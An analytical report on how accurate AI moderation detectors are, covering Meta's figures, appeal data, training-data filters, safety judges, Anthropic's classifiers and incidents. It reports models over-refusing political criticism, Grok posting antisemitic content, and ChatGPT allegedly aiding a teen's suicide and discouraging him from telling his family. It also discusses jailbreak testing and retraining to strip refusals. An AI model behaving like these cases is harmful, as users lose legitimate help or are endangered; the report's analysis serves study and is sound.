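Since December 2025, Meta has published one absolute measure of its mistakes, the precision of its removals, which is the share that were correct. The first figures, for the third quarter of 2025, were more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts them at around 91 and 92 percent at the end of June 2026. The share of Instagram removals that were wrong therefore fell from roughly one in eight to one in twelve.

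That improvement is consistent with Meta's claims about the new systems. But in 2025 Meta also narrowed its automated enforcement to focus on illegal and severe content, which could raise precision even if its detectors did not improve.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how Meta checks whether its enforcement was correct. People label samples of the content Meta has acted on, marking each item as a real violation or not. Sometimes two people label an item and a third settles any disagreement. The samples cover several languages and most types of enforcement. Meta publishes the result as a global average, so users cannot find out, for example, how often it wrongly removes posts in Tagalog or under its hate speech rule.

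A serious problem in one small category would barely change the overall precision figure. Hateful conduct accounted for about 4 percent of the posts and comments that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025. If the worldwide mix was similar, overall precision could still have been 91 percent even if every removal for hateful conduct was wrong.

Meta emphasizes that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. This adds little to the precision figure, because it follows from removing less than 1 percent of posts and making a mistake in a tenth of those removals. It is closer to the chance that a harmless post is removed, which is what most users care about. But people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1 percent of 200 billion is 200 million. The rate also varies. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026)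 says that a bug in late 2025 more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period".

Meta tracks the harmful posts that get through by reporting prevalence, an estimate of the share of all content views that go to posts that break its rules. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11 percent in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. Prevalence is a useful measure of what people see, but it doesn't measure recall, the share of harmful posts that detectors catch. Prevalence can rise because users post more harmful material, as Meta says happened with graphic violence in 2026, even if recall stays the same.

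A change in measurement can also look like a change in moderation. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07 to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025. Meta attributed the rise to better training and new procedures for the people who label the samples. It then announced that it would use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. The fall on Facebook appeared in the first report after that announcement. It is about the same size as the rise on Instagram, and some of it may also come from a change in measurement.

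### How much platforms automate

Facebook automated about 81 percent of its removals of posts and comments in the EU in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's transparency report. The share varied widely by type of violation.

| Reason for removal | Items removed | Share removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% |
| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 147,042 | 68% |
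| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% |
| All removals, including other reasons | 23,800,120 | 81% |

Spam made up almost half of the total, and without it the automated share falls to 66 percent. Software made far fewer of the removals for threats and bullying, where the meaning often depends on who is speaking to whom. These figures predate most of the switch to language models, so they are a rough baseline for it. Giving software nine-tenths of the work would be a radical change for threats but a small one for nudity. The comparison is inexact because the table counts removals, while the Financial Times' figures are for requests for review, many of which end with the post staying up.

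In its report, Facebook also states that people reviewed every user notice about allegedly illegal content, and that the median time to the first action was 9.2 hours. That time is counted from the notice, so it excludes how long the post was up before anybody reported it. About 19 percent of some 654,000 notices led Facebook to remove the content or restrict access to it.

Notices from trusted flaggers, organisations that national regulators designate for their expertise, appeared to lead to removals much more often. Facebook removed content after 317 of 401 such notices, or 79 percent. But Meta left out another 339 notices that it could not assign to either Facebook or Instagram, none of which led to a removal. If all of them concerned Facebook, the removal rate would be only 43 percent.

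Comparable records from other companies should be available in the EU's transparency database. Online platforms, except small ones, must send the European Commission the statements of reasons that the Digital Services Act requires them to give users, and the Commission publishes them. The statements record whether software detected the content or made the decision, so in principle anyone can calculate each platform's share of automated decisions.

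In practice the entries are hard to compare. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted in the database's first 100 days, and checked them against the companies' own transparency reports. The platforms only partly followed the intended structure, and a considerable fraction of the data was inconsistent. X's records had the most inconsistencies. The form caused some of the problems because it did not suit everything platforms needed to report. Platforms have had time to improve since then, but they still fill in the entries themselves.

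Even consistent records would not show whether the decisions were right, because the statements do not include the post. A researcher can learn that software removed a comment for hate speech but cannot read the comment. The database also covers only restrictions, so if a detector misses a threat and nobody acts on it, there is no entry. Since each decision counts once, a platform whose software deletes millions of spam comments will have a very high share of automated decisions even if people decide every difficult case.

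### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Appeals can let outsiders read disputed posts. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent dispute bodies that users can turn to under the Digital Services Act, decides whether platforms followed their own rules. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026 on six platforms, mostly Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. In the 2,907 cases where its staff could review the content, they overturned the platform's decision 59 percent of the time.

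| What the user challenged | Decisions after reviewing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform left a post up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Other dispute bodies have similar results. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, published by eucrim, reports that such bodies across the EU reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52 percent of the disputes they resolved.

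The share of appealed decisions that are overturned can be much higher than the share of all decisions that are wrong, because users with a good case are more likely to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and is wrong about 1,000 of them. If 20 percent of the wronged users appeal and 2 percent of the others do, reviewers receive 200 justified appeals and 180 unjustified ones. Reviewers who never made a mistake would overturn 200 of the 380 decisions, or 53 percent, although only 10 percent of the removals were wrong.

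With e for the share of decisions that are wrong, a for the share of wrong decisions that users appeal and c for the share of correct decisions that they appeal, the formula is

reversal rate = e × a ÷ (e × a + (1 − e) × c)

If c rises from 2 to 10 percent, perhaps because the platform adds a one-click appeal button, the reversal rate drops to 18 percent even though the platform's accuracy hasn't changed. The 52 percent reversal rate for removals is therefore compatible with Meta's claim that about a tenth of its removals are wrong, but it doesn't confirm the claim, because nobody knows a and c.

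Missing content distorts the figures further. In 7,378 cases, or 72 percent of all decisions, the platform did not provide the content and the Centre decided for the user by default. Counting these defaults as reversals would raise the overall reversal rate from 59 to 88 percent. Defaults were most common in disputes over suspended accounts. More than 5,000 of these disputes fell within the Centre's remit, but by the end of March it had received the content for fewer than 150. Platforms sometimes said they could not locate the post that led to the suspension. Outsiders cannot tell whether the cases that platforms documented were typical, so the 35 percent reversal rate for suspensions is a very weak guide to the rest.

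For posts that a platform left up, the Centre can often use the link that the user supplies, so it depends less on the platform's cooperation. In 1,006 of 1,433 such cases about hate speech, it found that the post broke the platform's own rules. Targets included Roma people, migrants and religious minorities. These findings are good evidence that platforms missed a substantial number of violations, all in posts that somebody had already reported. But they don't give the platforms' recall, because users and organisations chose which posts to dispute. For the same reason, comparing the 1,006 misses with the 35 wrongful removals for hate speech that the Centre found can't show that platforms are far too lenient.

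Winning a dispute does not always help the user much. Disputes at Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, and by then most of a post's potential readers had probably seen it or missed it. In one case, a photographer in Czechia complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, even though the picture met Meta's rule on blurring. Meta restored it the following March. The Centre also lacks consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions.

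### Audits of moderation services

Many smaller sites buy moderation from a technology company. They send each post to the company's service and get back a score or label. Anyone can pay to do the same, so researchers can audit these services without the company's cooperation, which they cannot do with Meta's internal systems.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries based on four datasets to five commercial moderation services. The services often treated words for groups of people, such as "black", as signs of hate speech. They wrongly flagged posts that argued against hate, slurs reclaimed by the groups they target, and posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people. All five also missed hate speech in coded language, especially against LGBTQ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

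A site that bought one of these services could thus remove the post about the insult on the bus but leave up a hostile message written in coded terms. The audit is better evidence about real moderation than a test of a research model, because it tested services that paying customers use. But it used existing datasets instead of customers' traffic and could not observe the thresholds and human checks that each customer adds. Hartmann and colleagues recommended that vendors give customers better guidance on setting thresholds and be more open about their services' limitations.

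A site's choice of vendor can matter as much as its rules. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems included general-purpose models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective. Different systems could give the same sentence very different hate speech scores, and the gaps were wider for some groups than for others.

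Part of this disagreement is legitimate, since the systems may define hate speech differently. The same score can also mean different things in different systems, so a customer could remove some of the differences by setting a separate threshold for each. That would not help where the systems disagree about which of two sentences is worse, or where they treat insults against one group more seriously than insults against another. The study used artificial sentences, so it doesn't measure how often the systems disagree on ordinary posts. All seven systems are also old, and newer ones may agree more.

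Two equally accurate systems can disagree often. Suppose each misjudges 8 of the same 100 posts, and only 3 of those mistakes are the same. Each system then makes 5 mistakes that the other does not, so their verdicts differ on 10 posts. If a platform replaced one with the other, its published accuracy would stay at 92 percent, but the verdict would change for one post in ten. Meta's move from Gemini to Muse Spark could have had a similar effect, and users would have had no warning because the written rules stayed the same.

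### Volunteer moderators and Wikipedia's rule

Volunteers moderate some of the largest sites on the web, including Wikipedia and most Reddit communities. They often write their own rules, and some have been much stricter about machine-written text than any big company. In March 2026 the editors of English-language Wikipedia adopted a rule against using language models to generate or rewrite article text. Editors may still use a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing or to help translate an article, if they check the result.

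Wikipedia's ban applies to text based on its origin, and most of the text it forbids is not hateful or threatening. Editors are concerned that generated text often breaks Wikipedia's existing requirements, for instance by citing sources that do not exist or do not support the claim. A complete ban spares volunteers much of the work of checking for these problems, but it also excludes some accurate paragraphs. That loss matters less to Wikipedia than it would to a social network, because an article can wait for another editor.

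Wikipedia's moderation is also much easier for outsiders to examine. Every article has a public history that normally shows each change, who made it and who reversed it, and editors argue about disputed changes on an open discussion page. Anyone can take a random sample of reversed edits and judge how many deserved to be reversed, which is impossible with posts that Facebook has removed. However, ordinary readers can't see the text of articles that administrators have deleted, and no site could publish a harassing private message to prove that it was right to remove it.

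A user whose edit disappears from Wikipedia can usually find out who removed it and ask that person why. Camille Hanson could not do this when she lost her business accounts. Wikipedia's volunteers are not necessarily more accurate than Meta's models, though. They make mistakes, disagree with each other and sometimes drive newcomers away, and someone has to sample the public record to estimate their error rate.

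## How detector quality affects the release of language models

Platforms run detectors on text that has already been written. Developers also run them much earlier, to choose a model's training data and to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. Mistakes at those stages are harder to correct. A user can appeal when a site deletes a post, but nobody hears about it when a filter drops a web page from a training set.

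### Filtering the training data

Developers have so much web text to filter that their filters must use little compute. Many are therefore word lists or small classifiers, which often flag text because it mentions a group of people rather than because it is hostile.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) found that filtering and similar methods made models worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) found a similar loss on African American English and traced it to toxicity datasets in which minority language happened to coincide with toxic labels, so the methods suppressed the language along with the abuse.

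A word list that Google used to filter the C4 dataset has the same fault. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the list removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), Stranisci and Hardmeier ran that list and six other filters on samples from Common Crawl, the public web archive, and counted how many sentences naming known people each filter removed. The table shows the results of four filters for people from Western countries.

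| Filter | Sentences naming men removed | Sentences naming women removed |
|---|---|---|
| C4 word list, mostly sexual terms | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Small toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Quality filter modelled on pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filters affect women most is true of the harm filters, but the quality filter removed far more text and affected men more. If a developer applied both the word list and the quality filter, and they acted independently, about 54 percent of the sentences naming men and 64 percent of those naming women would remain. So the harm filters probably affect which sentences about women remain more than how many. For example, a list of sexual terms removes sex education and medical advice along with pornography.

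In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared four training filters with three guard models. The C4 word list flagged 76.8 percent of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 percent of those that mentioned cisgender (not transgender) people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3 and 43.6 percent, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1 and 21.5 percent. A list of slurs flagged slightly fewer of the transgender mentions, because it had no slurs for transgender people.

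These rates are high because the comparison covered only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they do not mean that filters remove three-quarters of web text about transgender people. Some of the gap may also reflect real differences in content, since pornographic sites use many of the same words. But two linguistics students who read 500 of the sentences would have kept 88.5 percent of those that a filter flagged and 91.3 percent of those that a guard flagged. One sentence they would have kept praised a drag queen character apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the share of mistaken flags in ordinary text is probably lower.

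The word list's results also overlapped considerably with those of two of the guards. When a student asks a chatbot for help with an essay on transgender history, the model may therefore have learned less about the subject, and the guard may be more likely to interrupt it.

Better filters would reduce this damage, but removing every hateful page would also have a drawback. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues, which found that models trained on text filtered for toxicity were worse at recognising it. Guard models start out as general language models, so a developer that filters very thoroughly could end up with a weaker detector. Outsiders can rarely check how developers handle this trade-off. Of the 55 technical reports that Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed, those for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 did not mention filtering for toxicity.

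### Detectors as judges in safety tests

Before a release, developers send a model thousands of harmful requests and count the harmful answers. People cannot read every answer for each new version, so developers often use a detector to do the counting, and its errors affect the model's safety score.

Suppose a developer sends 1,000 requests to each of three models and uses a judge with a false positive rate of 5 percent.

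| Model | Truly harmful answers | Judge's recall | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Reported harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 80% | 32 | 48 | 8.0% |
| A after more safety training | 20 | 80% | 16 | 49 | 6.5% |
| B | 60 | 50% | 30 | 47 | 7.7% |

The extra training halved the number of harmful answers from model A, but the reported rate fell by less than a fifth. Even a perfectly safe model would have a reported rate of 5 percent. Model B gives 50 percent more harmful answers than model A, yet its reported rate is lower. This could happen if model B surrounded its harmful answers with polite disclaimers, which made hostile posts harder to detect in SoftHateBench.

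The error rates in the example are realistic. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports F1 scores of 79 to 83 percent for its detectors on two public test sets. The best judges that Chu and colleagues checked against human judgments were right about 80 percent of the time.

The formula for correcting counts of machine-written text also works here. For model A it gives (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 4 percent, which is the true rate. But the developer has to know the judge's recall and false positive rate on each model's answers. Using A's rates to correct B's score would give 3.6 percent instead of 6. People therefore need to label a sample of answers from every model in the comparison.

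Using a detector to choose a test's questions can also bias the test. Chu and colleagues generated 2,500 texts and used OpenAI's moderation service, which flagged 1,357 of them as harmful. They gave the flagged texts to chatbots in tasks such as translation, then used the same service to judge the answers. Any kind of harm that the service does not recognise would be missing from both the questions and the results. Two people confirmed that 400 of the flagged texts were harmful, but this check could not reveal harmful texts that the service had missed.

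A large difference between two models' harm scores can be meaningful even when the judge is inaccurate. Qwen3 gave a harmful answer in an average of 3.9 out of nine tasks and Llama 3 in 0.2, a gap that judging errors alone probably can't explain. A lead of one or two points over a competitor is much weaker evidence that a model is safer. Scores also become less informative as models improve, because false alarms make up a larger share of what the judge flags. Welbl and colleagues noticed this in 2021, when human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained after strong detoxification.

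### What live filters cost

The most detailed public figures on filters in live use come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check users' prompts to Claude and its responses. Anthropic writes a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content, uses language models to generate examples from it, and trains the classifiers on those examples. The classifiers target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their error rates do not apply to hate speech.

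| Version | Share of traffic refused | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | About 44% | – |
| 2025, improved, same weapons rules | About 1.74% | – |
| 2025, improved, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without the classifiers | 23.7% |
| 2026 | 0.05% | About 1% |

The prototype resisted attacks well but was useless as a product. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic first limited the improved versions to 0.5 additional percentage points of false positives on a collection of real multi-turn conversations, then looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks within that limit. In an automated test of the chemical weapons version, the classifiers and Claude together blocked 95 percent of attempts to get past the safeguards, compared with 14 percent for Claude's safety training alone. The extra refusals disproportionately affected people asking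 about chemistry.

The 2026 version uses less computation by working in two stages. A probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic and sends about 5.5 percent of it to a separate classifier, which considers each answer together with the question. The system then combines the two scores. This works well because, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other.

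Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the fall from 0.38 to 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop in refusals of harmless queries. But Cunningham and colleagues put the previous generation's refusal rate at 0.073 percent of live traffic, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. They counted every refused query, harmful or not, which makes 0.05 percent an upper limit on false refusals. Even so, more than half of the refused queries would be harmless if fewer than one query in 4,000 really sought help with such weapons.

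The evidence that the new system is also harder to beat is encouraging but limited. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. At the old rate, they would have expected to find three or four. If attempts were independent, a system no better than the old one would do this well about one time in nine.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that safety reasoning had used as much as 16 percent of all computing in some launches. Anthropic's earlier classifiers added 23.7 percent to computing, or about 19 percent of the total. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of computing for checks, then adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the model. A developer with an inaccurate detector therefore has to refuse more requests or use more computing, and its first users get most of the refusals.

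### The conditions on Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at hacking. On 9 June it made a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, generally available. The difference was a set of classifiers that detected requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user got a notice.

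Anthropic stated at the launch that these safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. This figure is not an error rate, because it includes requests that the classifiers were right to flag, and it is measured per session, not per request. If a typical session had ten requests, each with the same independent chance of a flag, 5 percent of sessions would mean about 0.5 percent of requests, which would still be ten times the rate for the 2026 weapons classifiers.

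The launch announcement's evidence on misses came from attack tests. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a whole class of requests. Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic accepted that it probably could not rule out such methods completely, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone could use them widely.

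A high false positive rate was easier to accept because flagged requests went to a weaker model, Opus, instead of being refused. If missing a dangerous request is 999 times as bad as sending a harmless one to Opus, the classifiers minimize expected harm by flagging anything with more than a 0.1 percent chance of being dangerous. If the only alternative were a refusal, and a refusal were ten times as bad as an answer from Opus, the threshold would rise to about 1 percent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

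The margin was widest in biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months, even for people who never ask about biology. In August, a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. Anthropic therefore came to consider most of the earlier flags unnecessary, though professional work in virology, toxicology and drug design still goes to a weaker model.

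A reported miss had consequences much sooner than these false alarms did. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this an escalation. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

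Anthropic found in its own tests that several weaker models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more routine coding by mistake. If Anthropic's account is right, the classifier interrupts programmers more often to prevent something that other models would do anyway. But the company could hardly have left a known weakness unfixed while asking the government to lift the controls.

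Anthropic initially did not tell users about a safeguard designed to make Fable 5 less effective at helping to develop advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company withdrew the covert part within days, after an outcry from researchers. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its apology: "We made the wrong tradeoff". Hidden limits are worse than visible ones even at the same error rate, because a user who gets a poor answer cannot tell that a detector caused it and so cannot report the mistake.

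The current Fable 5.2 has similar safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, so a web page or an attached file can trigger a switch. In some categories, including biology, users pay for a blocked request even if the model has not written anything. Anthropic says it charges because this disrupts coordinated attacks and because its false positive rates are lowest in those categories. It does not give those rates, so a biologist whose question is blocked pays without knowing how often such blocks are wrong.

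### False refusals

Researchers measure false refusals with harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe ones. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) has about 80,000 generated prompts that models are likely to refuse wrongly.

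Models refuse much more often on such a collection than in ordinary use. When Anthropic set thresholds for its 2025 classifiers, it let them add up to 5 percentage points of false positives on OR-Bench, ten times the limit for real multi-turn conversations. The collections are better for comparing two versions of a model. The comparison holds only for the kinds of request they contain, and neither collection focuses on political criticism.

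The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a March 2026 test in which the Board asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The models refused 34 percent of the requests about the restrictive places and 14 percent of those about the others. The Board sent the requests in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply.

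A detector counted the refusals here too, but its errors hardly matter. Refusals are much easier to recognise than harm. When the Board compared the detector with human labels on 390 responses, the detector found 201 of 206 refusals and wrongly counted 5 of 184 other answers as refusals. If those rates hold for the flyers and limericks, the corrected figures are 33 and 12 percent, so the gap is slightly larger than reported.

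The averages conceal large differences between models.

| Model | Refused, freer places | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro come from the same company but behaved quite differently, so developers can evidently avoid the pattern. The models' explanations did not help explain the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, once saying it could not criticise any political leader, but it wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

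The Board worries that models are spreading restrictive laws beyond the countries that passed them. Some refusals support this, such as one in which Gemini 3 Pro said it could not violate Thailand's laws against insulting the king. Taiwan fits this explanation less well, because it has strong protections for free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests about it, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four freer places. Models may have learned to avoid subjects presented as sensitive or dangerous in their training data, whatever the local law. The study covers too few places, only ten, to separate these explanations, and the Board acknowledges that it cannot determine the cause.

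Several models cited danger to the user as a reason for refusing, and a flyer against the Thai king can indeed put its author in prison. But the model could write the flyer and add a warning, and refusing does not help a Thai exile in Sydney who already knows the risk.

The Board had switched off the cloud providers' content filters, so it attributes the refusals to the models themselves. Improving only an external detector would not fix this problem. A developer would have to examine the training data and the examples of good and bad answers used in safety training, where a judge that wrongly labelled political criticism as harmful could teach a model to refuse it.

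### When anyone can download the weights

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can run it without the developer's classifiers, so the decision to publish the weights should depend on how the model behaves without them. In Anthropic's 2025 test, a Claude model blocked 14 percent of attacks with safety training alone and 95 percent with classifiers added. If Anthropic had published that model's weights, the relevant figure would have been 14 percent.

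Users can remove even the refusals built into a model by training its weights further. Chu and colleagues generated their harmful texts with CatMacaroni, a freely available "uncensored" version of a Mistral model that complies with every request. Users could retrain GPT-OSS in much the same way, although it generated no hate speech in the HateBench replication.

Filtering the training data is more durable, because a model cannot reproduce text it was never trained on until someone supplies it. This gives developers of open-weight models a good reason to filter carefully, but every copy of the model will also have the filter's mistakes. Filtering works better for rare technical knowledge than for hate speech, since a model can combine ordinary words into an insult that was never in its training data.

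Publishing weights also removes the chance to correct a mistake. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after launch and returned it with a retrained classifier less than three weeks later. A developer cannot do this with copies already on other people's computers. Hosting companies can still add a guard to an open-weight model, and platforms can still check what their users post. Detectors therefore remain useful against harmful public posts, but they offer much less protection to a person alone with a model that encourages self-harm.

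Open weights help with oversight because researchers can test the exact model that people use, try different filters with it and measure what each one blocks. With a closed model, they usually have to test the whole product and guess which part blocked a request.

### Whether detectors make a release safe or hide an unsafe model

Anthropic's case for Fable 5 was that good classifiers let the public use most of a powerful model's abilities while blocking the dangerous ones. Critics reply that the underlying model is still dangerous. According to Understanding AI, Fable 5 without its safeguards can hack as well as Mythos. Anyone who stole the weights, or found a broad enough way past the classifiers, would have those abilities.

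Both descriptions are accurate, and the right response depends on the kind of harm. Hacking skill is useful to people who defend software, and a developer cannot easily remove it without making the model worse at programming. If the only alternative is no public release, a well-tested filter that the developer can update quickly is a reasonable basis for release. Anthropic also disclosed that Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, and published test results for both.

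The filters and a new data-retention policy made it harder for outsiders to check Fable 5's safety. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker model. Some also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic had begun keeping all traffic for 30 days to help it detect attacks.

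The critics' argument is strongest for threats, hate speech and encouragement of suicide. A company has no reason to sell a model that produces such text and then filter it out, because a chatbot loses no useful ability if it never encourages suicide. Suppose one model writes 10 such answers per million without a filter, and another writes 1,000 per million but has a filter that stops 99 percent of them. Users of both models receive 10 per million. If new slang or an unfamiliar language reduces the filter's recall to 90 percent, users of the second model receive 100, while users of the first still receive 10. If developers published only the rate after filtering, the two models would look equally safe.

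## Case reports of failures in detection and response

A detector protects people only if someone responds properly to its flags. Suppose a developer's detector catches 95 percent of dangerous conversations, but the developer responds properly to only 40 percent of those. Only 38 percent of dangerous conversations then get a proper response (0.95 × 0.40). Catching 99 percent would raise that to about 40 percent, while responding properly to 80 percent of those caught would raise it to 76 percent. Controlled tests measure detection, but there is very little public data on how developers respond.

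Lawsuits, company statements and news reports describe responses, sometimes hour by hour. They can show that a failure is possible and how it unfolded, but not how common it is. A failure that ends in a death or an arrest reaches the courts and the newspapers, while a conversation that a company handled well usually goes unnoticed. Many of the details are also allegations that no court has tested.

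### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories in public posts on X, Musk's social network. Musk's businesses had both the prompts and the resulting posts, which are normally split between the developer and the platform.

xAI blamed an update that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to the technology site Maginative. The update contained outdated code that made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. xAI's apology, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes, describes the fault as "independent of the underlying language model". Musk gave a different explanation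 on 12 July. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt (the chatbot's standing instructions), but that too much "garbage" was coming from the model itself. Both could be partly right, if the code fed Grok extremist posts and the model was too ready to imitate them.

Whichever explanation is correct, checking Grok's answers before they were posted could have helped. In Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI first said that since learning of the content, it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". It also credited X's users with helping it find problems quickly. So there was probably no effective check on Grok's posts until then, and readers found the harmful ones. Judging by HateBench, existing detectors could have caught the most blatant posts but might have missed some of the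 subtler antisemitic tropes.

The faulty code ran for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July. Some posts probably stayed up longer, since Bloomberg Government reported shortly after 6 p.m. that xAI was still working to remove them. xAI froze Grok's account on X that evening but let people keep using the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. This was reasonable if the code alone was to blame, because xAI had already removed it. But if Musk was right about the model, private users were still talking to it, and nobody else could see and report what it wrote.

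xAI later rebuilt the system and promised to publish Grok's new system prompt, as JNS reported. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders check Grok's instructions, but it would not reveal a fault in separate code, which is where xAI located this one.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family see a warning sign and offered to draft a suicide note.

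The lawyers also allege that OpenAI's detectors scored every message and image and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of those, 181 scored above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, but OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. His parents learned about the chats by searching his devices after his death.

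If these figures are right, the main failure was in the response. Detection also failed, because a photograph of a noose that he uploaded on his last night allegedly scored 0 percent for self-harm. Anyone who had read his messages from the previous weeks would have understood the photograph, which is a good reason to consider an account's history as well as each new message.

The way a developer summarises that history also affects whether a rule detects a change. According to the complaint, Raine's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If a "chat" here means one message, the detectors flagged roughly 1 percent of his messages in both winter and spring. A rule based on the number of flags per week would therefore have caught an increase that a rule based on the share of messages flagged would have missed.

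The complaint presents the scores as OpenAI's own records. If the lawyers instead got them by running his saved chats through OpenAI's public moderation service, the scores would show what the detector could recognise, but not what anyone at OpenAI could have seen at the time. The complaint also cites OpenAI's claim that the service detects self-harm with up to 99.8 percent accuracy. That figure means little by itself, because signs of suicidal thoughts are so rare in ordinary ChatGPT messages that a program that flagged nothing would be even more accurate.

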